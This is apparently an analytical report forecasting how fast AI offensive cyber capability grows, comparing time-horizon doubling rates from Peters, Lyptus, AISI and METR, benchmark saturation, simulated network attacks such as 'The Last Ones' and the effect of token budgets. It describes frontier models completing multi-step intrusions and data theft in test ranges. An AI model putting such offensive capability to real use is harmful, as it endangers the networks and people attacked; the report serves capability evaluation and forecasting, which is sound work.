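AISI's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a rough cross-check. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes and resemble those in AISI's suite. On METR's tasks, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. If the same ratio holds for AISI's tasks, Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of roughly 64 to 96 minutes.

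Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. Counting back from Opus 4.6's 3.2 hours, assuming a doubling every 5.7 months, gives about 1.9 hours for that month. Lyptus's trend line is somewhat lower, because Opus 4.6 was above it. The AISI and Lyptus estimates agree to within a factor of about two, although they come from different tasks and experts. Peters's line gives about ten minutes for the same month.

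### Why the starting year changes the growth rate

Peters and Lyptus disagree about growth as well as level. Both series start with GPT-2, but Peters's doubling time is about five months and Lyptus's is 9.8. The difference comes mostly from the oldest models. Counting back from six minutes in June 2025 at five months per doubling gives GPT-2, released in November 2019, a horizon of about 0.03 seconds. Peters's line fits his data closely (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit), so his value for GPT-2 was probably close to this. But his shortest tasks take a person about a second, so a horizon that short is an extrapolation, and it means GPT-2 failed most of even the easiest tasks.

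Lyptus's chart, as The Decoder shows it, starts at about 30 seconds for GPT-2, which is a thousand times as long as Peters's figure, or ten doublings more. For the newest models, Lyptus's horizons are only about ten times as long as Peters's line would give. Because the revision raised the oldest horizons so much more than the newest, Lyptus's line has a longer doubling time.

Lyptus's two rates differ only because they start in different years. If growth speeds up partway through, a line fitted to all the models averages a slow period with a fast one. The end points give a rough idea of the difference. The horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 8.6 doublings in 75 months. If it doubled every 5.7 months in the 23 months between Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026), about four of those doublings happened then. The other 4.5 took 52 months,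 or more than 11 months each.

It is harder to say how much of this acceleration is real. Only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 represent the years before 2024, and no model is from 2023. Peters wanted to include GPT-4, but it was no longer publicly available. The three early models are much older than the rest, so they strongly affect the slope. If GPT-2's horizon had been measured at 7.5 seconds instead of 30, the horizon would have doubled 10.6 times by Opus 4.6, or once every seven months instead of every 8.7.

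The horizons of the old and new models also come from different kinds of task. A 30-second horizon reflects success mainly on command-line exercises, while a three-hour horizon depends on puzzles and real software flaws. The growth rate between them is accurate only if the people who estimated the task times judged a 30-second command and a three-hour exploit on the same scale.

A line that starts in 2024 avoids these problems but spans a change in model design. Its first models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, answer directly, while the next in Clark's list, o3, is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. If this change produced a one-time jump, a line drawn across it would be steeper than the growth before or after. The newest models should then have fallen below the line, but Lyptus found GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 above both of its lines, so growth had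 apparently not slowed by early 2026. For a forecast of the next year or two, 5.7 months is therefore the better of Lyptus's rates, and it may be too slow. The 9.8-month rate mostly reflects how long the field took to get from GPT-2 to the models of 2024.

### AISI's two estimates

Using only models released since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months for both the 50% and the 80% horizon.

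An estimate can change this much in three months because the series is so short. Over 15 months, a horizon that doubles every eight months grows 3.7-fold and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows ninefold, a difference of only a factor of 2.5. The uncertainty in a single model's horizon can be larger than that; METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12. One or two strong models at the end of such a series can nearly halve the doubling time. AISI lists the small number of models among its sources of uncertainty and notes that the earlier estimate used even fewer.

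Leaving out any one model barely changes the February figure (4.1 to 5.0 months), but this check would not detect an error that affects all the models, such as a bias in the human times.

Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reports on a letter of 15 April 2026 in which UK ministers warned businesses that the cyber capabilities of frontier AI were doubling roughly every four months, compared with every eight months before. Ministers wrote after AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview, so the four-month figure may reflect more than the February estimate. If it is only 4.7 months rounded down, the rounding raises the implied growth over two years from 34-fold to 64-fold. The warning, as reported, also leaves out the conditions that define the February estimate, including the 80% success rate, the token cap and the self-contained tasks. AISI calls the exponential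 curve an imperfect model and not a prediction.

### Models that outgrew the tasks

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trend lines. If the 80% horizon had grown from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes at 4.7 months per doubling, it would have been about 40 minutes in April 2026, or 28 minutes at eight months per doubling. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and AISI found that it also solved the sixth every time without the cap.

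These results clearly exceed the trend, but AISI could not measure by how much. Its suite had reached *saturation*, meaning that models solve nearly all the tasks and the test no longer measures differences between them. A fitted curve estimates a horizon from the task length at which failures become common, and these two models rarely fail even on the longest tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds on 97% of its attempts at ten-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon must be longer than ten hours, and estimating it requires extending the logistic curve past the last data point, so the estimate depends on β, the steepness of the curve. With β at 0.6, a typical value on METR's tasks, the success rate falls to 80% after task length doubles another 3.5 times, to about 110 hours. With β at 0.3, that takes seven doublings, and the horizon is about 1,250 hours. AISI says its tasks are too short to determine how quickly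 reliability falls off.

AISI estimated the uncertainty in its horizons by resampling tasks and runs 1,000 times per model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes wide uncertainty bands for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a chart whose axis reaches four days, eight times the length of the longest task. AISI could not calculate a horizon for either model without the token cap. In May 2026, it left open whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

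Lyptus's benchmarks were also becoming too easy for the newest models. Peters noted in his 2025 update that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset of Cybench at the first attempt. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 80% of the tasks in November 2025, up from 40% for GPT-5 in August. The longest human time in the summary of Lyptus's tasks is 6.8 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon of 3.2 hours is within that range, but GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon of 10.5 hours with the larger budget is beyond it and depends on the same kind of extrapolation.

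A cyber range provides one data point beyond 12 hours. According to The Decoder, AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours for "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Judged by this attack alone, Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is a little above 20 hours and GPT-5.5's is below 20 hours. AISI does not use its ranges to estimate horizons, because it had only two. Agents on the ranges could also use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap on the narrow tasks.

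For later models, AISI has mostly reported other measures. In July 2026, it compared open-weight and closed models by their average success rate on 70 narrow tasks, ranging from novice to expert difficulty. On 1 December, it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a new range that simulates a well-protected company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median run lengths of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither figure can extend the series because both measure machine time rather than human work.

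The announcement bears on the question AISI left open in May. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute calls the rate of progress since April "striking" and sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow. That makes an isolated break less likely. The announcement does not provide a new doubling time, because both models solved Zero Energy on every completed run, which gives only a lower bound on their ability.

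## Do cyber tasks follow the same doubling rate as general software tasks?

A forecaster who applies METR's trend to hacking assumes that cyber horizons double as fast as software horizons. The table lists measured doubling times for both in months (METR publishes its figures in days).

| Study | Tasks | Models since | Success rate | Limit per attempt | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Cyber | 2019 | 50% | 15 or 25 tool calls on puzzles | about 5 |
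| Lyptus | Cyber | 2019 | 50% | 2 million tokens | 9.8 |
| Lyptus | Cyber | 2024 | 50% | 2 million tokens | 5.7 |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | not stated | 50% and 80% | not stated | 8 |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | late 2024 | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 2019 | 50% | ample tokens | 6.5 |
| Kwa and colleagues | Software | 2019 | 80% | ample tokens | 6.7 |
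| METR, January 2026 | Software | 2023 | 50% | ample tokens | 4.3 |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 2024 | 50% | ample tokens | 2.9 |
| AISI's fit of METR's data | Software | late 2024 | 80% | ample tokens | 4.2 |

"Ample" means that METR gives its agents enough tokens for their scores to level off, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) explains. The cyber studies cap the tokens for each attempt at a level where more would still help.

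### Which rates to compare

Cyber horizons grow faster than software horizons, at nearly the same pace, or half as fast, depending on which rows a forecaster picks. Since 2019, Peters's cyber horizon has grown faster than METR's software horizon, and Lyptus's has grown more slowly. The two cyber studies are not independent. Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, a report to his funders, that his grants led to the formation of Lyptus Research. With Lyptus's new human times, the doubling time rose from 5 months to 9.8 months. If Lyptus's times are better, cyber horizons have grown about two-thirds as fast as software horizons since 2019, though that figure depends heavily on three very old models.

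For models since 2024, Lyptus estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber tasks, and METR estimates 2.9 months for software tasks. At those rates, the cyber time horizon grows 18-fold in two years and the software horizon about 300-fold. AISI estimates 4.7 months for cyber and 4.2 for software, which gives 34-fold and 52-fold growth. A forecaster who applies the software rate to cyber would therefore overestimate cyber growth over two years by a factor of 1.5 if AISI's estimates are right, and by a factor of 16 if the Lyptus and METR estimates are right.

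AISI's two estimates are more directly comparable because AISI fitted both itself, at the same success rate, and started both around the arrival of reasoning models. Its fit to METR's data begins with OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024. The two fits still use slightly different sets of models and different token budgets. The token cap on AISI's cyber tasks probably makes cyber growth look too slow, because newer models gain the most from extra tokens. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens. Without the cap, the half-month difference between the two doubling times might disappear or reverse.

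The uncertainty ranges overlap for the cyber and software rates that AISI compares. Its cyber rate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI leaves out any one model, a range that includes the software rate of 4.2 months. That range lies within METR's 95% interval for software since 2023, which runs from 3.5 to 5.3 months. Leaving out one model at a time understates the uncertainty, so the true overlap is larger. METR gives no interval for its 2.9 months, and neither Clark nor The Decoder reports one for Lyptus's 5.7, so we can't tell from these figures whether the twofold difference is more than noise.

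There is reason to distrust the 2.9-month estimate in particular. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time for models from 2024 at 143 days, or 4.7 months. With 2025 models added, the old task suite gave 3.6 months for the period since 2024, and the new suite then gave 2.9. On the new suite, GPT-4o (May 2024) had a horizon of about five minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) about an hour and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 5.3 hours. The horizon therefore doubled every 2.6 months over the first nine months and every 3.7 months over the next nine. A trend that starts in 2024 includes the jump to reasoning models, while AISI's trend starts with o1-preview and misses part of it.

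The choice of success rate probably affects the estimated doubling time less than the start date does, because the 50% and 80% time horizons grew at nearly the same pace both on METR's software tasks and in AISI's November estimate for cyber tasks.

That November estimate is also the best reason to be careful with AISI's pair of figures. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 was then 5.4 months, so the same kind of comparison would have shown cyber growing about two-thirds as fast as software. Three months of new results made the two rates nearly equal, so the claim that they match rests on a few models released around the end of 2025.

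### Rate and level

Two horizons can double at the same pace and stay far apart. Errors in the human times can affect the distance between them, the pace, or both, and a little algebra separates the two effects. Suppose an evaluator's estimate t′ of a task's length relates to the true length t by

t′ = c · t^k

Every model's measured horizon h′ is then related to its true horizon h by log2(h′) = log2(c) + k · log2(h). The constant c shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The exponent k multiplies the slope, so a true doubling time of D months appears as D / k. If the people who set the times are ten times faster than METR's contractors on every task, c is 0.1, k is 1, and only the level is wrong. If they underestimate the times for easy tasks but not hard ones, k is above 1 and growth looks too fast.

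Kwa and colleagues ran into the second kind of error on software tasks. When they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, they found a doubling time of around 70 days, half the 143 days from their own suite for 2024. They attribute the difference to SWE-bench's time estimates, which assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code and so make the easiest bugs look much shorter than they were for contractors. The twofold gap between these two sets of software tasks is as large as the gap between Lyptus's cyber rate and METR's software rate since 2024.

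The human times for the easiest InterCode puzzle and the hardest Cybench puzzle are 13 doublings apart in Peters's cyber study and 6.4 doublings apart in Lyptus's. Peters's range is about twice as wide in doublings, and his doubling time since 2019 is about half as long as Lyptus's. The two studies may have used different puzzles from these sets, so the match between these ratios could be partly accidental, but an error in the human times is enough to explain a difference in doubling time of this size.

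Peters found that cyber horizons were ten times shorter than software horizons, but this describes their level, not their doubling rate. The gap in his data was probably larger. He compared his six-minute cyber horizon with METR's 60-minute software horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but his tests included the stronger o3, for which Kwa and colleagues measured 110 minutes. Using o3's software horizon makes the gap about 18-fold.

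Part of this gap may exist because Peters took his human times from elite competition teams. When a LessWrong reader objected that these times do not represent a typical expert, Peters agreed that this could explain much of the gap. In METR's own experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers of the same code, so the choice of people alone can produce a gap as large as his. The rest may arise because exploits are brittle, as Peters also suggested.

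Later measurements show a much smaller gap.

| Model | Cyber horizon | Software horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of mid-2025 | 6 minutes at 50% (Peters) | 110 minutes at 50% (o3, Kwa and colleagues) | 18-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 minutes at 80% (AISI) | 20 to 41 minutes at 80% (converted from METR's 50% horizons) | 1.3- to 2.6-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.2 hours at 50% (Lyptus) | about 12 hours at 50% (METR) | 4-fold |

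The conversion for Sonnet 4.5 divides METR's two estimates of its 50% time horizon, 122 and 164 minutes, by the usual factor of four to six. The figure for Opus 4.6 is imprecise because METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours is consistent with any gap from 2-fold to 21-fold.

The gap between cyber and software shrank in those months because the later cyber studies timed the tasks differently and gave agents more room to work, not because hacking caught up with programming. On Lyptus's own trend, cyber grew more slowly than software, which would have widened the gap. The token cap may also account for part of the remaining gap, since GPT-5.3 Codex's 10.5 hours with the larger budget is close to what METR measured for Opus 4.6 on software. If horizons double every four months, a fourfold gap puts cyber eight months behind software, and a twofold gap puts it four months behind.

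### Other kinds of task

In July 2025, METR examined how far its software trend carries over to other kinds of work. It used only existing public scores on nine benchmarks, covering science questions, mathematics contests, programming, operating a computer through its screen, video questions and driving. The method needs the time humans take on the tasks and the scores of many models. For multiple-choice tests, METR added a floor to the success curve, so a model guessing among four answers is expected to get a quarter right.

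When METR had scores for separate groups of tasks, such as easy, medium and hard, it fitted both the horizon and the steepness β. When it had only an overall score, it set β to 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. For example, if a model scores 70% on a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of 10-, 40- and 160-minute tasks, setting β to 0.6 gives a horizon of about 130 minutes. If the true β is 0.3, the horizon is about 315 minutes. On METR's own suite, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method, but METR warns of large errors when the horizon is far from the typical length of the tasks.

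On the intellectual benchmarks (science questions, mathematics and programming), the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. METR's software suite was in the middle of this group. Computer use, which requires an agent to click through websites or desktop programs, had a similar doubling time but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, which put it about two years behind. This lag is consistent with the size of the gap, since a 50-fold difference is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months each. A gap this large can have a simple cause. On one computer-use benchmark, the developers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they examined.

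Driving improved far more slowly, with a horizon that doubled about every 20 months. METR took the average distance that Tesla's driver-assistance system covers between human interventions, converted it to minutes, and multiplied by ln(2), about 0.69. If interventions occur at a constant rate, this gives the time the system has a 50% chance of driving without one. General AI progress therefore does not guarantee the same growth rate in every domain, though METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slowing.

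The comparison did not include a dedicated cyber benchmark. METR listed CVE-Bench, the set of real web-application flaws that Lyptus later used, only as a candidate for future work. The comparison still suggests that time horizons in an intellectual domain with its own benchmark will probably double every two to six months. Peters's rate, AISI's February rate and Lyptus's rate since 2024 all fall toward the slow end of this range. The range is wide, however. Over two years, a six-month doubling time multiplies a horizon by 16 and a two-month doubling time multiplies it by 4,096. METR also suspects that its sample favors fast growth, since people tend to publish benchmarks for skills that are about to improve.

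Forecasting from task length can break down because the same models on the same tasks can show quite different doubling rates at different success thresholds. Clark summarizes MIT research in which workers judged AI output on about 3,000 office tasks from a US catalogue of occupations. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the length of tasks that frontier models completed with 50% success rose from 3–4 hours to a week. At 70% success, it rose from one minute to one hour. Counting a week as 40 hours, task length doubled about every 4.3 months at 50% success and every 2.5 months at 70%.

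This is because success barely depends on task length in this kind of work. Those figures imply a β of about 0.11 at the start and 0.16 at the end, compared with 0.6 on METR's suite. METR treats a horizon as meaningless when β is below 0.25 for most models on a benchmark, so it would have excluded this one. Cyber tasks seem to behave more like programming, since AISI's doubling rates are equal at two success levels. But if β turned out to be low for long cyber tasks, a cyber doubling time would mean little unless it was reported with its success rate.

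### Cyber tasks inside METR's suite

METR's software trend already includes some cyber tasks. METR describes its suite as consisting primarily of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. The cyber tasks come mainly from HCAST, which contributes 97 tasks to the 2025 suite, in 46 families covering cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. Some of the exercises that take only a few seconds also involve security, such as one in which the model has to pick the file most likely to contain a password.

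Kwa and colleagues do not report how many tasks in their suite belong to each domain. Cyber tasks can make up at most 57% of the suite, because 97 of its 170 tasks come from HCAST. The true share must be far lower, since HCAST also covers three other domains. If the four domains were equally large, about 24 of the 170 tasks would be cyber, or one in seven. Cyber tasks' weight in the fitted horizon could differ from their share of the suite, because METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

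Cyber tasks probably make up a small share of the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, while METR counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 suite. If Cotra's count covers only software engineering, at most 12 of the long tasks are other kinds of work. The seven machine-learning problems from the original suite, rated at eight hours each, would account for most of those 12, leaving about five for cyber and general reasoning combined.

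This overlap pulls the two measured rates together, but only slightly. As a rough model, let the growth rate of METR's horizon, in doublings per year, be an average of the software rate and the cyber rate, weighted by the share s of cyber tasks:

METR's rate = s · cyber rate + (1 − s) · software rate

With AISI's figures, METR's rate is 2.86 doublings per year, or one every 4.2 months, and the cyber rate is 2.55. If cyber tasks make up one in seven of METR's tasks, the remaining software tasks double every 4.1 months. If they make up a third, the remaining tasks double every 4.0 months. So the difference between the cyber and software rates cannot be much larger than it appears when METR's cyber tasks are included.

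The shared models are a more important link because a burst of progress at one company shows up in both series. AISI cites METR's trend as further evidence for its own and writes that rapid growth was consistent across the "independent data" it examined, but only the tasks and the human times are mostly independent.

METR's suite could also support a cleaner comparison than any in the table. Its cyber and software tasks share one timing procedure, one pool of contractors and one set of agent runs, so fitting each domain separately would remove most of the differences in method. Outsiders could do this because METR publishes its raw data, but with only a handful of long cyber tasks, the cyber horizon for the newest models would be very uncertain.

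### Would shared causes keep the rates equal?

Peters called the similarity of the two rates unsurprising because he thought the same advances in scale, training and computation drive both. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), AISI similarly suggested in April 2026 that offensive cyber skill may emerge as a byproduct of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. It had just found that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of its expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from a different company. Because the two models achieved similar scores within weeks of each other, a lucky discovery at one company is an unlikely explanation. The scores are consistent with general gains at both companies, but also with both companies training hard on security problems at the same time.

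Programming and hacking both require changing approach when something fails, and o1 seems better at this than an earlier model. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 version and 32 by o1. The GPT-4 version failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 runs, and o1 in two. Hacking consists largely of trying things that do not work, so this improvement should help there at least as much as in programming. However, failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, although o1's failures came from harder tasks.

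In a simple model, cyber and general software horizons could double at the same rate even if cyber horizons are shorter. METR credits Toby Ord with the observation that a long task may be a chain of steps that must all succeed. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake at a constant rate of λ per hour of human work. It finishes a task of t hours with probability exp(−λt), so its 50% horizon is ln(2) / λ. Because exploits are brittle, cyber tasks have a higher λ and a shorter horizon. If general progress halves λ for both kinds of task, both horizons double and the ratio between them stays the same.

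The ratio changes if some cyber errors do not respond to general progress. A horizon of three hours corresponds to an error rate λ of 0.23 per hour. If half of those errors came from something models cannot learn to overcome, such as targets that return no information, the horizon could never exceed six hours. The cyber series had not leveled off by early 2026, and Mythos Preview completed AISI's 20-hour simulated attack in six of ten attempts, so any such ceiling is well above most of the trend data.

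Evidence from messy software tasks also favors a constant ratio. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 factors that make real work harder than a test, including limited resources and a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks of a given length, but their scores improved at a similar pace on messy and clean ones. Some of these factors resemble what Peters described in hacking. However, a single mistake often has serious consequences in an attack on a live network, and very few tasks in the suite share this important feature.

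Cyber capability could also grow faster than the general trend. METR notes that companies can easily improve on benchmark tasks through reinforcement learning (practice on automatically scored problems) because such tasks are cheap to run and score. Capture-the-flag puzzles are ideal for this because a program can score an answer by comparing two strings. A company that trained a model heavily on these puzzles would raise the model's cyber time horizon without a matching rise in other skills, and a forecast based on the general trend would miss the increase.

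The software around the model can also make the two rates differ. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports that a system with an expert-designed scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and organizes its work, scored nine out of nine in a test of finding flaws, while the autonomous version scored zero. The scaffold took months to design and drew on specialist knowledge of software weaknesses. AISI deliberately keeps its scaffold simple and fixed, so its doubling time does not include gains from better scaffolds, and those gains may come at different rates in cyber and programming.

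The strongest recent sign of a difference came from Mythos Preview. The model was far above the trend on AISI's cyber suite, but adding it to METR's data shortened AISI's estimate of the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. The tests were too easy to measure the difference, so it is still unknown how much further the model had advanced in hacking than in programming.

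## What do trends in compute predict about cyber capability?

Two kinds of compute matter in a cyber forecast. A company uses training compute once, to build a model. Each attempt at a task then takes more compute, which evaluators limit with a token budget. Only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, but anyone with access to a model can pay for a larger token budget. A forecaster who doesn't separate the two can mistake the effect of a larger token budget for an improvement in the model.

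### More tokens per attempt

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to run models for long. Older models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports on longer runs of newer models by AISI and the security company Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and reads the result. In both setups, software condensed the earlier part of a run so that the agent could continue after filling its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

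Older models gained from the larger token budgets, and models released in November 2025 gained more. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points for each. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. A run at the 50-million cap cost AISI only about $10 on average and always less than $60.

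McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the point where the gains stop. The team, mostly from AISI, used 71 CTF tasks and ten models, from o3 (April 2025) to Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), with five attempts per task and a cap of 50 million tokens. For each model they calculated how steeply the success rate was still rising over the last doubling of the budget:

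g = (y(cap) − y(cap / 2)) / log10(2)

Here y is the success rate in percent, and dividing by log10(2), about 0.30, converts the gain to percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model counted as still improving if g was at least 1, and all ten models met that threshold.

The bar for "still improving" was low. Each model made 355 attempts, so one extra success between 25 and 50 million tokens gives a g of 0.94, and two give 1.9, which was enough to qualify. Models solved 8% of AISI's tasks only between 10 and 50 million tokens, which is better evidence that late gains matter.

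The results vary more on AISI's range The Last Ones, where the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models there, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still completing more steps at the cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it, and Mythos Preview had leveled off close to the end of the attack. According to AISI, no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could carry out the attack.

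Software tasks gain less from extra compute. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real projects. On TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks through a command line, going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens added 1.3 points. That gain is small partly because the budget rose by less than half a doubling. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models gained almost nothing beyond 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps where a model can search, test a result and try again, and an agent attacking a computer can do all three.

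*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a benchmark of offensive tasks, rose unevenly with the money spent per task, as agents used the extra budget to explore longer, run more commands and recover from errors more often. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some weaker runs, and additional spending brought no meaningful improvement. If this pattern holds for other defensive tasks, cheaper tokens will help attackers more than defenders, but one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

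Irregular calculates the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this cost first fell as the token budget grew, because short runs almost never succeeded. It later rose because the extra tokens went into runs that had already gone wrong. Forecasts of what attackers can afford should use the budget with the lowest cost per success, and forecasts of what a model can do at any price should use the largest budget.

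### Why a cap fails the longest tasks first

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI compared the cheapest successful run on each task with the time a human expert needs. It used 78 of its own CTF tasks, which 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 had attempted. It also used 211 of METR's software tasks and 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025. In both sets, the tokens an agent needed followed a power law:

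tokens = k · t^a

In this formula, t is the human time, k is a constant, and the exponent a was roughly between 0.7 and 1.0. If a task takes a person twice as long, the agent uses twice as many tokens when a is 1 and 1.6 times as many when a is 0.7.

If a task that takes an expert t hours needs k × t^a tokens, an agent with a budget of B tokens will run out on any task longer than (B / k)^(1/a) hours. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours and needed at least 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. If every task needed tokens at that rate, with a equal to 1, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would stop agents on all tasks longer than an hour and 40 minutes, and a cap of 50 million would stop them only above 33 hours. Agents fail tasks below the limit because they lack the skill, but above it even a skilled agent fails. These extra failures all fall on long tasks, so the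 fitted success curve drops earlier and the estimated horizon is too short.

Long runs use up tokens quickly, partly because an agent rereads its whole history before each action and those tokens count toward the budget. In McFadyen and colleagues' main setup, the history could grow to 130,000 tokens before the software condensed it. At that length, 2.5 million tokens allow about 19 more actions, and 50 million allow about 385.

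However, the relation between human time and tokens is loose, and the task length that a token cap allows varies. Mythos Preview solved even AISI's longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, which would be impossible if each hour of human work took 1.5 million. A self-contained puzzle probably takes fewer tokens per hour of human work than an attack across many machines, and newer models also waste fewer tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions, which is a steeper rise than its fitted exponent implies. If an hour's work takes two million tokens, a 40-hour week takes at most 80 million, the figure when a is 1. A forecaster can use human time to tell which tasks a cap is likely to cut off, but not to calculate how many tokens a given attack will need.

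### How the budget changes a cyber horizon

Lyptus reran GPT-5.3 Codex with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, a test The Decoder also reports. The 50% horizon doubled 1.8 times while the budget doubled 2.3 times. At a fixed budget, better models would need ten months to bring the same gain at Lyptus's doubling time since 2024 (5.7 months), or 17 months at its doubling time since 2019 (9.8 months).

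According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the rerun probably overstates the effect of the extra tokens because it covered only the failed tasks. The model got a second chance at tasks it had failed by bad luck, but tasks it had solved by good luck still counted as solved. If two independent attempts each succeed 29% of the time, at least one succeeds about half the time. With β at 0.6, a model's success rate falls to 29% on tasks 1.5 doublings longer than its 50% horizon, so a second attempt with no extra tokens could lengthen the horizon by up to 1.5 doublings. The real effect must be much smaller, because models fail many tasks every time they try, but it will account for some of the 1.8 doublings.

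AISI avoided this problem by scoring the same runs at several budgets, counting a run as a failure at a given budget if it had not succeeded within that budget. *Beyond Success Rate* calls such paired comparisons the most credible kind of evidence about budgets. The table compares AISI's results with the Lyptus rerun.

| | Success rate | Token budget | Cyber horizon | Horizon doublings per budget doubling | Months of progress at a fixed budget |
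|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 2 to 10 million | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 0.76 | 10 (at 5.7 months per doubling) |
| AISI, one recent frontier model | 80% | 2.5 to 50 million | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 0.60 | 12 (at 4.7) |
| AISI, current frontier | 80% | 2.5 to 50 million | 2 to 14 hours | 0.65 | 13 (at 4.7) |

The three figures in the fifth column are close. Lyptus's is the highest, which is consistent with second attempts helping. A reasonable estimate is that a cyber horizon grows by about 0.6 to 0.7 doublings for each doubling of the token budget. Raising the budget from a typical test cap to 50 million tokens lengthens the horizon about as much as a year of new models does.

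The token budget also changes the growth rate. For models released in the year before its study, AISI found that the trend line for the 80% horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This comparison uses only cyber tasks, since METR's data was used only to relate tokens to task length. If the 4.7-month doubling time AISI measured at the lower cap since late 2024 also holds for that year, the doubling time at 50 million tokens is 4.7 / 1.6, or about 2.9 months. The horizon would then grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

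At that rate, task length would be growing faster in cyber than in software, where it doubled every 4.2 months in AISI's fit of METR's results. The cyber results with the larger token budget are the fairer comparison, because METR's agents also have ample tokens. But the two fits cover different periods, so this only suggests that software's small lead over cyber at 2.5 million tokens may come from the token cap.

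The trend line is steeper at the larger token budget, so new models gain more from extra tokens than old ones did. The doubling time is 4.7 months at the smaller budget and 2.9 months at the larger, so the gap between them widens by 1.5 doublings a year. The sevenfold gap at the frontier would have been about 2.4-fold a year earlier.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on the CTF suite, solved them more consistently and used fewer output tokens for each. The first two gains were largest on hard tasks. Using fewer tokens helps at both small and large budgets, but many hard tasks can be solved only with a large budget, so a low cap hides much of the progress. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

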